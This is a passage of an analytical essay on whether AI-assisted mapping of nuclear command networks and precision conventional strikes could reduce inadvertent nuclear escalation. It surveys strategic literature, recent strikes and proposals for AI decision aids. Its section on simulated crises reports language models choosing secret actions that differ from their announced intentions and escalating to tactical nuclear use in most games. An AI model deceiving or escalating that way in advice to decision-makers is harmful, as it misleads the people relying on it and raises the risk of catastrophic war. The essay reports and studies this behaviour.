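# Could AI Mapping of Command Networks and Precision Strikes Reduce Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation?

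## What is inadvertent escalation, and how could a conventional strike cause it?

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a deliberate action that the other sees, unexpectedly to the first, as crossing a threshold. In a war between nuclear-armed states, the gravest case would start with a conventional attack, on a radar or radio transmitter for instance, and end in nuclear use that neither government wanted when the fighting began. The political scientist Barry Posen described the idea early on in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article about NATO's northern flank. Interest has revived since the late 2010s because the United States, Russia and China now run more of their nuclear and conventional operations through the same satellites, radars and communication links, and have better conventional weapons for attacking those systems.

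Some analysts think artificial intelligence could lower the danger. If software could identify which parts of an enemy's network serve nuclear forces, an attacker could avoid striking them, and the side under attack might use similar tools to judge the attack's purpose. How much this would help depends on how the danger arises and how large it is, and specialists disagree sharply about its size.

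### Nuclear command systems and what they share

A nuclear command system (often called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the sensors, communications, command posts and procedures through which leaders receive warning and control nuclear forces. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, and command posts pass that information to the few people with authority to order a nuclear strike. Transmitters, satellites and aircraft carry orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers, and procedures stop unauthorized people from giving those orders. Because missiles are of little use if orders cannot reach their crews, a state can lose much of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, even if all its warheads survive.

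Each radar, relay, satellite ground station or headquarters is a node in this network. A node is nuclear-relevant if its loss would weaken a state's ability to warn of nuclear attack or to control its nuclear forces. A nuclear-relevant node is shared if conventional forces also use it.

The three largest military powers all have shared nodes. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear strike and also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles, as Acton, Li and Zhao explain in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018). Russia's big ground-based radars warn of incoming nuclear missiles and track objects in space, which could help Russian forces attack American satellites. China uses the same very-low-frequency transmitters on its coast to reach both its attack submarines and its nuclear-missile submarines, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge told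 a US congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021). An American admiral fighting a naval war would want to silence those transmitters, which are large, fixed and easy to find, but doing so would also cut Beijing off from its nuclear-armed submarines.

Analysts use "entanglement" to describe the ways nuclear forces and their support systems mix with, or are exposed to, non-nuclear forces. It includes shared nodes, missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and nuclear and conventional units based side by side. States have sometimes entangled their forces for reasons other than deterring attack. The Soviet Union and then Russia put nuclear and general-purpose forces on the same bases for economic and administrative reasons, according to a Carnegie Endowment volume of Russian and Chinese views on entanglement.

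In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, lists four trends that increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber and anti-satellite weapons, are a growing threat to command nodes. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely increasingly on nodes that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States removed backups after the Cold War to cut costs. And all three militaries have been adding attacks on enemy command networks to their plans for conventional war.

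Which nodes are shared can also change even if the nodes themselves do not. Acton gives the example of long-range conventional gliders, hypersonic weapons that ground radars would mostly fail to detect. If the United States deployed them, Russian early-warning satellites that previously had no role in conventional war would become the best way to detect them, and American planners would then have a reason to attack those satellites.

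### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Writers usually distinguish three kinds of escalation. A 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the standard definitions. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the act will cross a rival's threshold. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised action, such as a crew firing at the wrong target or an officer launching without orders.

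"Inadvertent" describes the earlier act, the strike on the radar. If nuclear use follows, a leader on the receiving end will have chosen it deliberately. A theory of inadvertent escalation therefore has to explain both why the attacker misjudged how the other side would see the strike and why that side would then do something so dangerous.

The categories also overlap in practice. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a case in which a third party hacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, and the state mistakes the intrusion for the start of a rival's first strike. The hack is intentional, and the state's response would be deliberate, but it would be based on the mistaken belief that the rival had attacked.

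Posen developed his argument at length in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), where he describes escalation as naturally accompanying conventional land, sea and air warfare. In Johnson's summary, Posen attributes inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

The security dilemma is a standard idea in international relations. What one state does to make itself safer often makes another less safe, and the second state cannot be sure that the first meant no harm. This happens during wars as well as before them. In one of Talmadge's examples, an American fleet sinks Chinese attack submarines to protect its own ships, which also removes the escorts that guard China's missile submarines. Beijing may not see that the fleet's motive was defensive.

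Posen uses "the fog of war" to mean the confusion of leaders who must act on late, partial and contradictory reports. The enemy causes some of this confusion on purpose. Talmadge points out that blinding the opponent is a standard part of American military practice, so Chinese leaders would probably have a poor real-time picture of their own forces just when they most needed to know whether American forces were hunting their nuclear weapons.

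A military with an offensive doctrine plans to win quickly, so it will hit command networks early and deep inside enemy territory. Acton gives the example of the Baltic, where NATO has kept only small forces and relies on rapid reinforcement. In a war with Russia, the United States would therefore probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command nodes, to give reinforcements time to arrive. Stationing larger forces in the region beforehand would annoy Moscow in peacetime, but it would reduce the need for such strikes and so the risk of escalation.

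### Acton's three routes

Posen's causes explain why a strike might go wrong in general, while Acton traces how a strike on a shared node could lead to nuclear use. He calls such strikes incidental attacks because the attacker, in trying to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, also weakens its nuclear command system. He described three routes to nuclear use in a 2018 policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, and with Li and Zhao in the paper of the same year.

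Crisis instability is the oldest of the three and applies mainly when the United States is the attacker. For example, Russia might threaten American satellites, and the United States might respond by destroying a Russian early-warning radar because it can also guide attacks in space. Russian leaders already worry about an American first strike. Having lost part of their warning, they may suspect that attacks on their missiles will follow and fear that American missile defences would intercept any that survived. They would then have a motive to make their forces harder to destroy, by dispersing mobile missiles or putting bombers on alert, or to threaten nuclear use so that the strikes stop. American leaders may read either step as preparation for a nuclear attack and respond. In the extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down. Acton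 and colleagues also describe a more dangerous variant, in which the loss of early-warning satellites leads Russia to begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it can fire them at very short notice if its radars also fail or detect an incoming strike.

Actions other than a strike on a shared node can also lead to escalation by this route. A country whose submarines are being hunted may be unable to tell whether the attacker is after its conventional or its nuclear-armed boats. An attacker may destroy a nuclear missile because it looks like a conventional one. The victim of a cyber operation may find code planted only to gather intelligence and mistake it for a weapon.

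In the misinterpreted warning scenario, the United States is the target of the conventional strike. Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences keep intercepting them. Russian commanders attack the American early-warning system to get their missiles through. But the same system also helps defend the American homeland against a small nuclear strike, so officials in Washington wrongly conclude that Russia is preparing limited nuclear strikes on the United States. They fear an imminent nuclear attack. The survival of their own arsenal, which is the concern in crisis instability, is a minor concern here because neither Russia nor China could easily disarm the United States.

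The damage-limitation window can lead to escalation even if no one misreads anything. American strategy has long aimed to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. This requires very good intelligence and tracking, since mobile missiles are hard to find, and much of that information passes through shared nodes. If China started destroying those nodes in a conventional war, American leaders might correctly believe that China had no plan to use nuclear weapons. They might still reason that if the war turned nuclear a week later, the United States would already have lost its means of limiting the damage, so it must act now if it is going to act at all.

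On all three routes, Acton expects lesser responses to be more likely than nuclear use. A government might issue a nuclear threat, or the United States might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia to protect its remaining satellites. These steps also escalate the conflict, because threats create commitments and the first strikes deep inside a country can end whatever restraint had kept the war limited.

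### How serious is the risk?

It helps to write the risk as a product. For a given conventional war,

P(nuclear use by this path) = P(strike on a shared node) × P(alarm, given the strike) × P(nuclear use, given the alarm)

where alarm means that the owner concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the strike endangers its nuclear position. Someone who puts the three factors at 90, 30 and 2 per cent gets about half of one per cent. Raise only the last factor to 20 per cent and the answer is above five per cent. These figures are purely illustrative, but they locate the quarrel. The worried camp has strong arguments about the first two factors, the sceptics direct most of their fire at the third, and any tool that helps attackers choose targets, or helps victims interpret attacks, can act only on the first two.

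Talmadge has made the most detailed case about China. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), she argued that Chinese leaders might see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad response" to a conventional campaign that was eroding their nuclear forces, despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. According to her 2021 testimony, conventional and nuclear brigades of the DF-21 missile report to the same bases and may share supply depots and perhaps command networks. The longer-range DF-26 reportedly carries either a conventional or a nuclear warhead on the same launcher, so any strike on a DF-26 unit would hit a nuclear-capable one. She also said that attacks on radars and air defences near the coast would open corridors towards nuclear forces further inland.

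Talmadge concedes that no single one of these losses need alarm Beijing, and that China would still have intercontinental missiles far to the west of any fighting over Taiwan. She worries that if several occurred in the same week, leaders with poor information might infer that Washington had begun a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on nuclear forces or their command system to prevent or limit retaliation. They could then use a nuclear weapon against an American air base, or explode one at sea as a signal. The US Defense Department has accepted at least the beginning of this sequence. In the Defense News article *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* (2020), Ankit Panda and Acton pointed to a 2019 Pentagon report, which acknowledged that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could also damage nuclear command and create pressure to use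 nuclear weapons or lose them.

Talmadge's historical evidence is the Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969. China started a skirmish and at first dismissed Moscow's veiled nuclear threats. After learning that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other countries, Chinese leaders became convinced three times that a nuclear strike was imminent, and once suspected that an aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. They put their own primitive missiles on alert. Soviet archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to carry out the threat. The crisis is good evidence that leaders in a conflict can greatly overestimate the danger of attack, but weaker evidence about how frightened leaders respond, since China eventually agreed to negotiate. Talmadge calls the risk of Chinese nuclear use "still very low in absolute terms", though growing.

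In a Harvard seminar, the Belfer Center's *Sino-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang named three drivers of escalation: the vulnerability of China's nuclear forces, the unplanned mixing of its nuclear and conventional weapons, and the fog of war. He applied them to a missile campaign and a submarine campaign, and recommended that China distinguish its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. But his article *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2021), which examines use-or-lose pressure, unauthorised or accidental launch, and damage limitation, concludes that the risk is "extremely low", provided that both sides take precautions and show restraint in planning and operations. The low estimate therefore partly assumes the behaviour that people worried about entanglement are asking for.

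Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, go much further. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), they argue that the theory never explains why a leader would choose nuclear use, and that its proponents, when pressed, answer "use it or lose it", meaning that a leader would fire nuclear weapons before the enemy could destroy them. They consider this a false dilemma, because the leader could also surrender, negotiate, hit back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse missiles or make threats. Firing first at a country with a secure second-strike capability is close to the worst choice, they argue, because it invites the very attack the leader fears. They say a limited strike would not help either, because it works by threatening further strikes, and a state that is losing its arsenal cannot make that threat convincing.

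They also raise a practical objection about dual-capable aircraft. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away leaves six minutes to identify it, reach the national leadership, decide, transmit orders and launch. They think hardly any state could use its weapons before losing them, even if it wanted to. Entanglement may even help keep the peace, because dual-use systems increase the number of targets a disarming strike would have to destroy, and fear of escalation may deter attacks on shared systems.

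Finally, they cite past episodes that did not lead to nuclear use. Nuclear-capable American bombers flew conventional raids in the Korean War. India used the nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in later clashes. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

Kroenig and Massa's argument is very strong against the idea that a leader would calmly order a large first strike because a radar has stopped working. It is weaker against the routes to escalation that Acton describes. Several of the alternatives they offer the frightened leader (alerts, dispersal, veiled nuclear threats) are intermediate steps on the route Acton calls crisis instability, so they agree with him about the leader's next move but disagree about where it leads. They do accept that alerts and delegated launch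 authority might raise the risk of an accident, which they call plausible and worth further study. Their argument also applies less well to the damage-limitation window, where the state that feels pressed to act is the stronger one and does not fear losing its arsenal.

The historical evidence is also more limited than it appears. In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, Benjamin Bahney and Anna Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory agree that the major powers have used dual-capable aircraft and missiles for decades without nuclear escalation. They see the danger in threats to shared command and warning systems, which cyber and anti-satellite weapons now put at risk from the first days of a conflict. Most of Kroenig and Massa's cases concern the use of dual-capable weapons. Only the Iraq case concerns the destruction of a command system, and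 Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no nuclear-armed state has suffered anything comparable and that no two nuclear powers have fought a large-scale war.

Other sceptics dispute the first factor. Talmadge had quoted one expert as putting the odds of a US-Chinese nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), that expert replied that her argument assumes the United States would launch a full-scale air and missile assault at once, and overlooks how high the nuclear threshold would be on both sides. The reply has some merit, but it supports a restrained campaign and does little to show that an unrestrained one would be safe.

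Few numerical estimates exist. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports an expert forecast of a 1.3 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030, rising to 3.4 per cent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region. The forecast covers every path to nuclear use, including deliberate ones, and accounts for the possibility that no war occurs. The risk from strikes on shared nodes must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

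### Three recent strikes

Since 2024, attackers have hit nuclear-related assets of nuclear-armed states in at least three well-known cases, and no nuclear weapon has gone off. This is only weak evidence against the theory of inadvertent escalation. Even if every such strike carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, which would be very high, three strikes would still have a 73 per cent chance of causing none (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At a 1 per cent chance per strike, the figure is 97 per cent. Three strikes without nuclear use are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. The cases also may not closely resemble the war that Acton has in mind.

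In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. They damaged at least one of two radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reported that satellite images of the other site, Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. That was at best partly true of Armavir. Acton calculated that its radar could detect ballistic missiles only over a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and that Orsk, which faces Kazakhstan, had no meaningful role in the war. The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned about the attacks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to prevent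 them.

Russian doctrine explicitly allows nuclear use after non-nuclear attacks on the nuclear command system, and Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian warning radars met that condition. Yet Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, thought a nuclear response would be disproportionate and therefore unlikely, because the warning system has some redundancy and the strikes probably did little to its overall performance. He worried that Moscow might expect to lose more radars, perhaps at American instigation. Since both camps predicted that Russia would not respond with nuclear weapons, the outcome does little to show which is right. A victim also has far less reason to suspect that a nuclear strike will follow when the attacker has no nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none and could not have followed the drones with a disarming strike. Nor could Iran, which damaged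 a US-made early-warning radar in Qatar in 2026, as photographs described by The Aviationist (2026) show.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks, and launched them at several air bases, including one in eastern Siberia. The service said the drones could fall back on AI guidance if they lost their signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M bombers, which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia called the operation terrorism. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond, and within the week Russia fired a large salvo of conventional missiles and drones at Ukraine.

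This was a heavier blow than the damage at Armavir, and Russia's muted nuclear reaction is evidence against the simplest versions of the use-it-or-lose-it argument. But bombers matter less to Russia's second-strike capability than its land-based missiles and submarines, and the drones hit neither. The attack was also over within hours. Crisis instability arises only when the attacked state sees its deterrent eroding and expects the erosion to continue, and Russian leaders could see that their remaining forces were ample.

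India's strike on Nur Khan air base on 10 May 2025 comes closest to the theory, because both sides had nuclear weapons and were fighting each other directly. The base, in Rawalpindi next to the capital, houses transport and refuelling aircraft and is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Indian missiles wrecked vehicles and damaged buildings at the base but did not hit the headquarters. Pakistan struck Indian bases in return. Its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister then denied that one was scheduled. A ceasefire followed the same day, after American officials telephoned both governments.

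A sceptic can point out that Pakistan's leaders had many options and chose conventional retaliation and a truce. But the announcement closely resembles the nuclear signal that Acton expects before any nuclear use, and fear of where the fighting was heading may be part of why it stopped that evening. If so, the danger helped end the fighting, and the quiet ending does not prove that there was no danger. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a cruise missile flying towards the base carried a nuclear warhead.

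## What do the optimists say AI could change?

The hope that AI could make conventional war between nuclear powers less dangerous rests on three claims. The first is that software could produce a good map, meaning an attacker's estimate of which nodes exist in the enemy's network, how they connect and which are nuclear-relevant. The second is that commanders with such a map could carry out discriminate strikes, which disable their intended target and leave nuclear-relevant functions intact. The third is that AI might help the side under attack with attack characterisation, its judgement of who is attacking what, on what scale and for what purpose.

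Writers who are hopeful about AI and nuclear risk tend to defend one of these claims, or a similar one, and few would accept the whole case.

Mapping has the least support. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, wrote that machine learning could search large volumes of intelligence for patterns, even where the data conflict or an enemy has tampered with them. Mapping requires roughly that ability, but Johnson was describing software that spots preparations for a nuclear strike. He also thinks military AI is destabilising overall, and would rather separate nuclear systems from conventional ones than trust anybody to tell them apart. A more practical argument for mapping is that the tools are already arriving. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is prioritising AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work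 over AI for nuclear operations, and has used it for the first two in Iran. Any map would probably come from that conventional work, if the data allow one.

Attack characterisation has more open advocates. A specialist quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) argued that if the United States can trust AI with satellite images and intercepted messages, it should also use AI to help with nuclear decisions, because an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists merging warning-sensor data as a possible use, but warns that software doing this would almost certainly have mistaken an American training tape, loaded by accident in 1979, for a real attack. Johnson expects better awareness to give commanders more time. Most of these examples are about detecting a nuclear attack, whereas a leader who has just lost a radar to a conventional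 missile must work out what the attacker means to do next.

The claim about discriminate strikes is much older than modern AI. It also fits the view Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, held in 2018 that, for the time being, the most promising ways to reduce the risk were steps a state could take alone. Leaving a radar off a target list is one such step.

### Precision as a means of restraint

In *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), a report by the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, the veteran American nuclear strategists Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter made an influential argument that precision permits restraint. NATO then planned to threaten nuclear escalation if its conventional defences failed. The commissioners thought this threat was losing credibility because carrying it out would start a war that would destroy NATO's own side. They wanted forces that could defeat an attack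 without destroying what they were defending.

Accuracy made this possible. An explosion's blast radius grows with the cube root of its yield, so a weapon that lands twice as close needs about an eighth of the yield to do the same damage to a hardened target. The commission plotted this trend and concluded that some cruise missiles could already destroy such targets with conventional warheads, and that some intercontinental missiles would be able to within a decade. According to *Discriminate Deterrence*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the report, the commissioners believed existing technology could hit fixed targets at any range to within one to three metres. Attackers would then need fewer weapons, civilians would suffer less, and both governments would have a better chance of limiting the war.

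Yet the commissioners used "discriminate" to mean sparing civilians, and they were quite willing to hit command networks. They recommended conventional strikes deep in enemy territory, and gave Soviet command centres as an example of a suitable target for selective nuclear attack. A general who followed this advice could have destroyed a shared headquarters with an accurate strike and badly frightened Moscow. Even with accurate weapons, an attacker needs to know what a building is used for, and AI is supposed to provide that information.

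### Command posts left off the target list

American nuclear planners had thought about sparing command posts well before 1988. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, uses declassified papers to describe the nuclear war plan that Richard Nixon inherited in 1969. The plan contained "withholds", which let leaders exclude certain targets from an attack. For instance, they could hold back strikes on the main command sites in Moscow and Beijing to keep a line of communication open.

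The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (1973), written for a White House review of nuclear policy, sets out the reasoning more fully. The group recommended sparing the enemy's national command, communication and surveillance systems so that its leaders could see what kind of attack they were under, restrain their own forces and negotiate. Nixon's directive of January 1974, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), called for options whose limits could be "clearly and credibly communicated to the enemy".

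The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) turned the idea into targeting rules three months later. For an attack on the aircraft that threatened NATO's European members, it put national government, national military control and "attack assessment" targets off limits. For an attack on the Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States, it made sparing those targets optional, and the targets to be destroyed included the sensors Soviet leaders would need to launch their missiles in time. A planner who knew what a radar did could therefore use that knowledge to protect it or to target it, depending on the orders.

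Officials disagreed at the time about whether the other side would have noticed the restraint. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, expected the Soviets to look for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, replied that they might escalate through misunderstanding. General John Meyer, who ran Strategic Air Command, doubted that they would regard anything beyond a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. The working group conceded that the approach might fail against an enemy who would accept any loss or who had no means to pause and think. The smallest option in the existing war plan also used 2,500 warheads, and an enemy hit by that many would have had little reason to think about the few sites left standing.

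No one ever carried out these plans, so they are evidence of little more than what planners were willing to write down. A conventional campaign would be easier to recognise as limited but harder to plan. The 1974 rules covered national headquarters and warning systems whose purpose was fairly clear, whereas shared nodes are more numerous and their purpose is often unclear.

### A tool that flags red lines

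The nearest modern proposal comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US government. The State Department's arms control bureau had asked CNA how AI might raise or lower nuclear risk by about 2035. The team reviewed the literature, tabulated how the United States, Russia and China already used AI in nuclear operations, and drew up a notional set of AI-equipped nuclear forces for 2035. Experts then held two one-day workshops on how those forces might interact in a crisis, and the team combined the results with existing work on deterrence. The findings are structured expert judgement, as the team did not build or test a system.

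McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could compare the two sides' standard procedures and flag conflicts between them. An American missile test, exercise or reconnaissance flight that is routine in peacetime might cross an opponent's red line in a crisis, and a warning beforehand could stop a commander from provoking the opponent by accident. Such accidental provocation is very close to the definition of inadvertent escalation, so this proposal is the study's best support for the optimistic case. But the tool would judge actions rather than identify nodes, and the examples don't include bombing. The idea would have to be extended considerably before it could help a targeting officer decide which relay to leave alone.

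They also say AI could help leaders facing a nuclear attack to assess it better, and propose software that favours de-escalation when it offers options. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which they think nuclear war would have followed from the actions most of John F. Kennedy's advisers favoured. Two dissenters helped to prevent those actions. They are much less hopeful about conventional forces. They class AI-enabled improvements to these forces as having an uncertain effect on nuclear risk, partly because a state with improved forces might threaten a rival's existence without using nuclear weapons.

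Their own warning about training data counts against the red-line tool. Crises and wars are rare and each is different, so most of the data come from peacetime, and the same act can mean different things as a conflict develops. In their example, software trained on peacetime data might treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for nuclear retaliation, although in a war that has already killed thousands it could be a step down from bombing. Red lines also change as a conflict develops, so a tool that learned them in peacetime would be least reliable when commanders most wanted its advice.

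### Putting numbers on Beijing's response

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes a more ambitious AI tool in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). It would estimate how China might respond to each American strike option. The estimates would draw on a model of Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, assumptions about Chinese aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake.

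Peters gives the example of a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on Hainan, the island where China keeps nuclear-missile submarines. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and 2 per cent of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would weigh these figures alongside other information, and people would still make the decision. Peters does not claim that AI can map a command network or that strikes can spare parts of it. Planners would use his model after the mapping, to estimate how an adversary might respond to a strike on a given target. He would also use it to choose among American nuclear strikes, so restraint is only one of its purposes.

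Nobody could check the probabilities that matter most. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 12 per cent chance happen about 12 per cent of the time, and checking this requires a record of outcomes. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has ever used one against a nuclear-armed opponent. In the Hainan example, the two nuclear responses add up to 12 per cent. To reject that estimate as too high at the usual 5 per cent level, an observer would have to see 24 comparable strikes pass without a nuclear response (0.88 to the power of 24 is about 0.047). Testing the 2 per cent figure for Hawaii in the same way would take 149 strikes.

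Part of the forecast is easier to test. States have often retaliated, or chosen not to, after conventional attacks, so one could at least compare the 68 and 20 per cent figures with past cases. A model might also usefully rank targets, putting a coastal supply depot below a submarine base, even if none of its probabilities were right. But a commander shown "10 per cent" will probably read it as a measurement, so a version of the tool that gave only rankings would be less misleading.

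Peters says that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is reasonable, but the argument depends mostly on whether AI can do this. He includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, among the technologies the Pentagon should adopt, and researchers have begun to test how such models behave in nuclear crises.

### Language models in simulated crises

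In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models against one another at King's College London: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

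In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor gesture to complete surrender, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

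The models' forecasts bear most directly on Peters's idea. They were often decent without deadlines, when Claude missed its opponent's move by an average of 85 points and Gemini by 149, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But they could fail badly under deadlines. In one game, Gemini identified GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it did, then predicted a conventional mobilisation on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. Payne found that the models often identified the danger signs and still forecast restraint. He also cites an earlier finding by Lamparth and colleagues that language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a US-China crisis and unable to reflect real differences between opponents. The second weakness would be a problem for a tool built on profiles of Chinese leaders.

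These were games between programs, with a winner every time, and they cannot show how well a purpose-built model would predict officials in Beijing. In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI released a larger and calmer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varies the deciding country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

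Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of escalation answers were nuclear, almost all of them threats. Every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. But all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues stress that some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, and that they had no correct answers or human answers for comparison. Consistent models were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

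One could easily turn such variation into percentages of the kind Peters wants by asking the model the same question a thousand times and counting the answers. Those percentages would measure how often the model gives each answer, not how likely China is to launch.

The two studies also gave very different results for GPT-5.2, which was tested in both. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation answers. Part of the gap arises because a game gives the model many chances to use them. At 2 per cent a turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, which is roughly the average length. Rivalry, memory, deadlines and the goal of winning presumably account for much of the remaining gap. A planner would have to know which set-up resembles a real Politburo meeting, and at present there is no way to tell.

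### Four conditions

Suppose an American commander wants to blind the air defences along part of China's coast without making Beijing fear for its nuclear forces. AI can help in the way the optimists hope only if four conditions hold.

The map must be accurate. If it misses a nuclear-relevant node, the commander may destroy that node without knowing its nuclear role. If it wrongly flags too many ordinary nodes, there will be little left to attack and officers will start to ignore the map.

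Planners must then use the map to avoid striking the sites it marks. Whether they do depends more on their orders and the temptation to strike than on the software. A commander who is losing aircraft to a radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may decide to accept the nuclear risk of attacking it. The 1974 targeting rules already allowed for both sparing such sites and attacking them.

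The strike must affect only its intended target. A bomb that hits nothing on the protected list can still cut a cable or power supply that a nuclear headquarters relies on.

Finally, the other side must recognise the restraint. Chinese leaders must see that their warning and launch systems still work, and expect them to keep working, even if they doubt American goodwill. Better attack characterisation would help, provided leaders trusted it.

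Because all four must hold, their chances multiply. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it have held, all four will hold about 41 per cent of the time. Suppose that success in all four cuts the illustrative 30 per cent chance that a strike on a shared node causes alarm to 5 per cent, while any failure leaves it unchanged. The average chance then falls to about 20 per cent, but this gain disappears if planners, reassured by the map, carry out 50 per cent more strikes.

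## Can AI work out which parts of a command network serve nuclear forces?

An accurate map requires three inferences. Suppose a satellite photographs a fenced hilltop compound with a mast. Software or an analyst must recognise the mast as a military radio relay, work out which other sites it exchanges messages with, and judge whether orders to nuclear forces would pass through it in a war. Researchers have tested object recognition extensively, but they have tested methods for inferring links between sites mostly on civilian networks and in simulations. They have had hardly any way to test judgements about nuclear roles, because governments keep those roles secret.

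### Finding the objects

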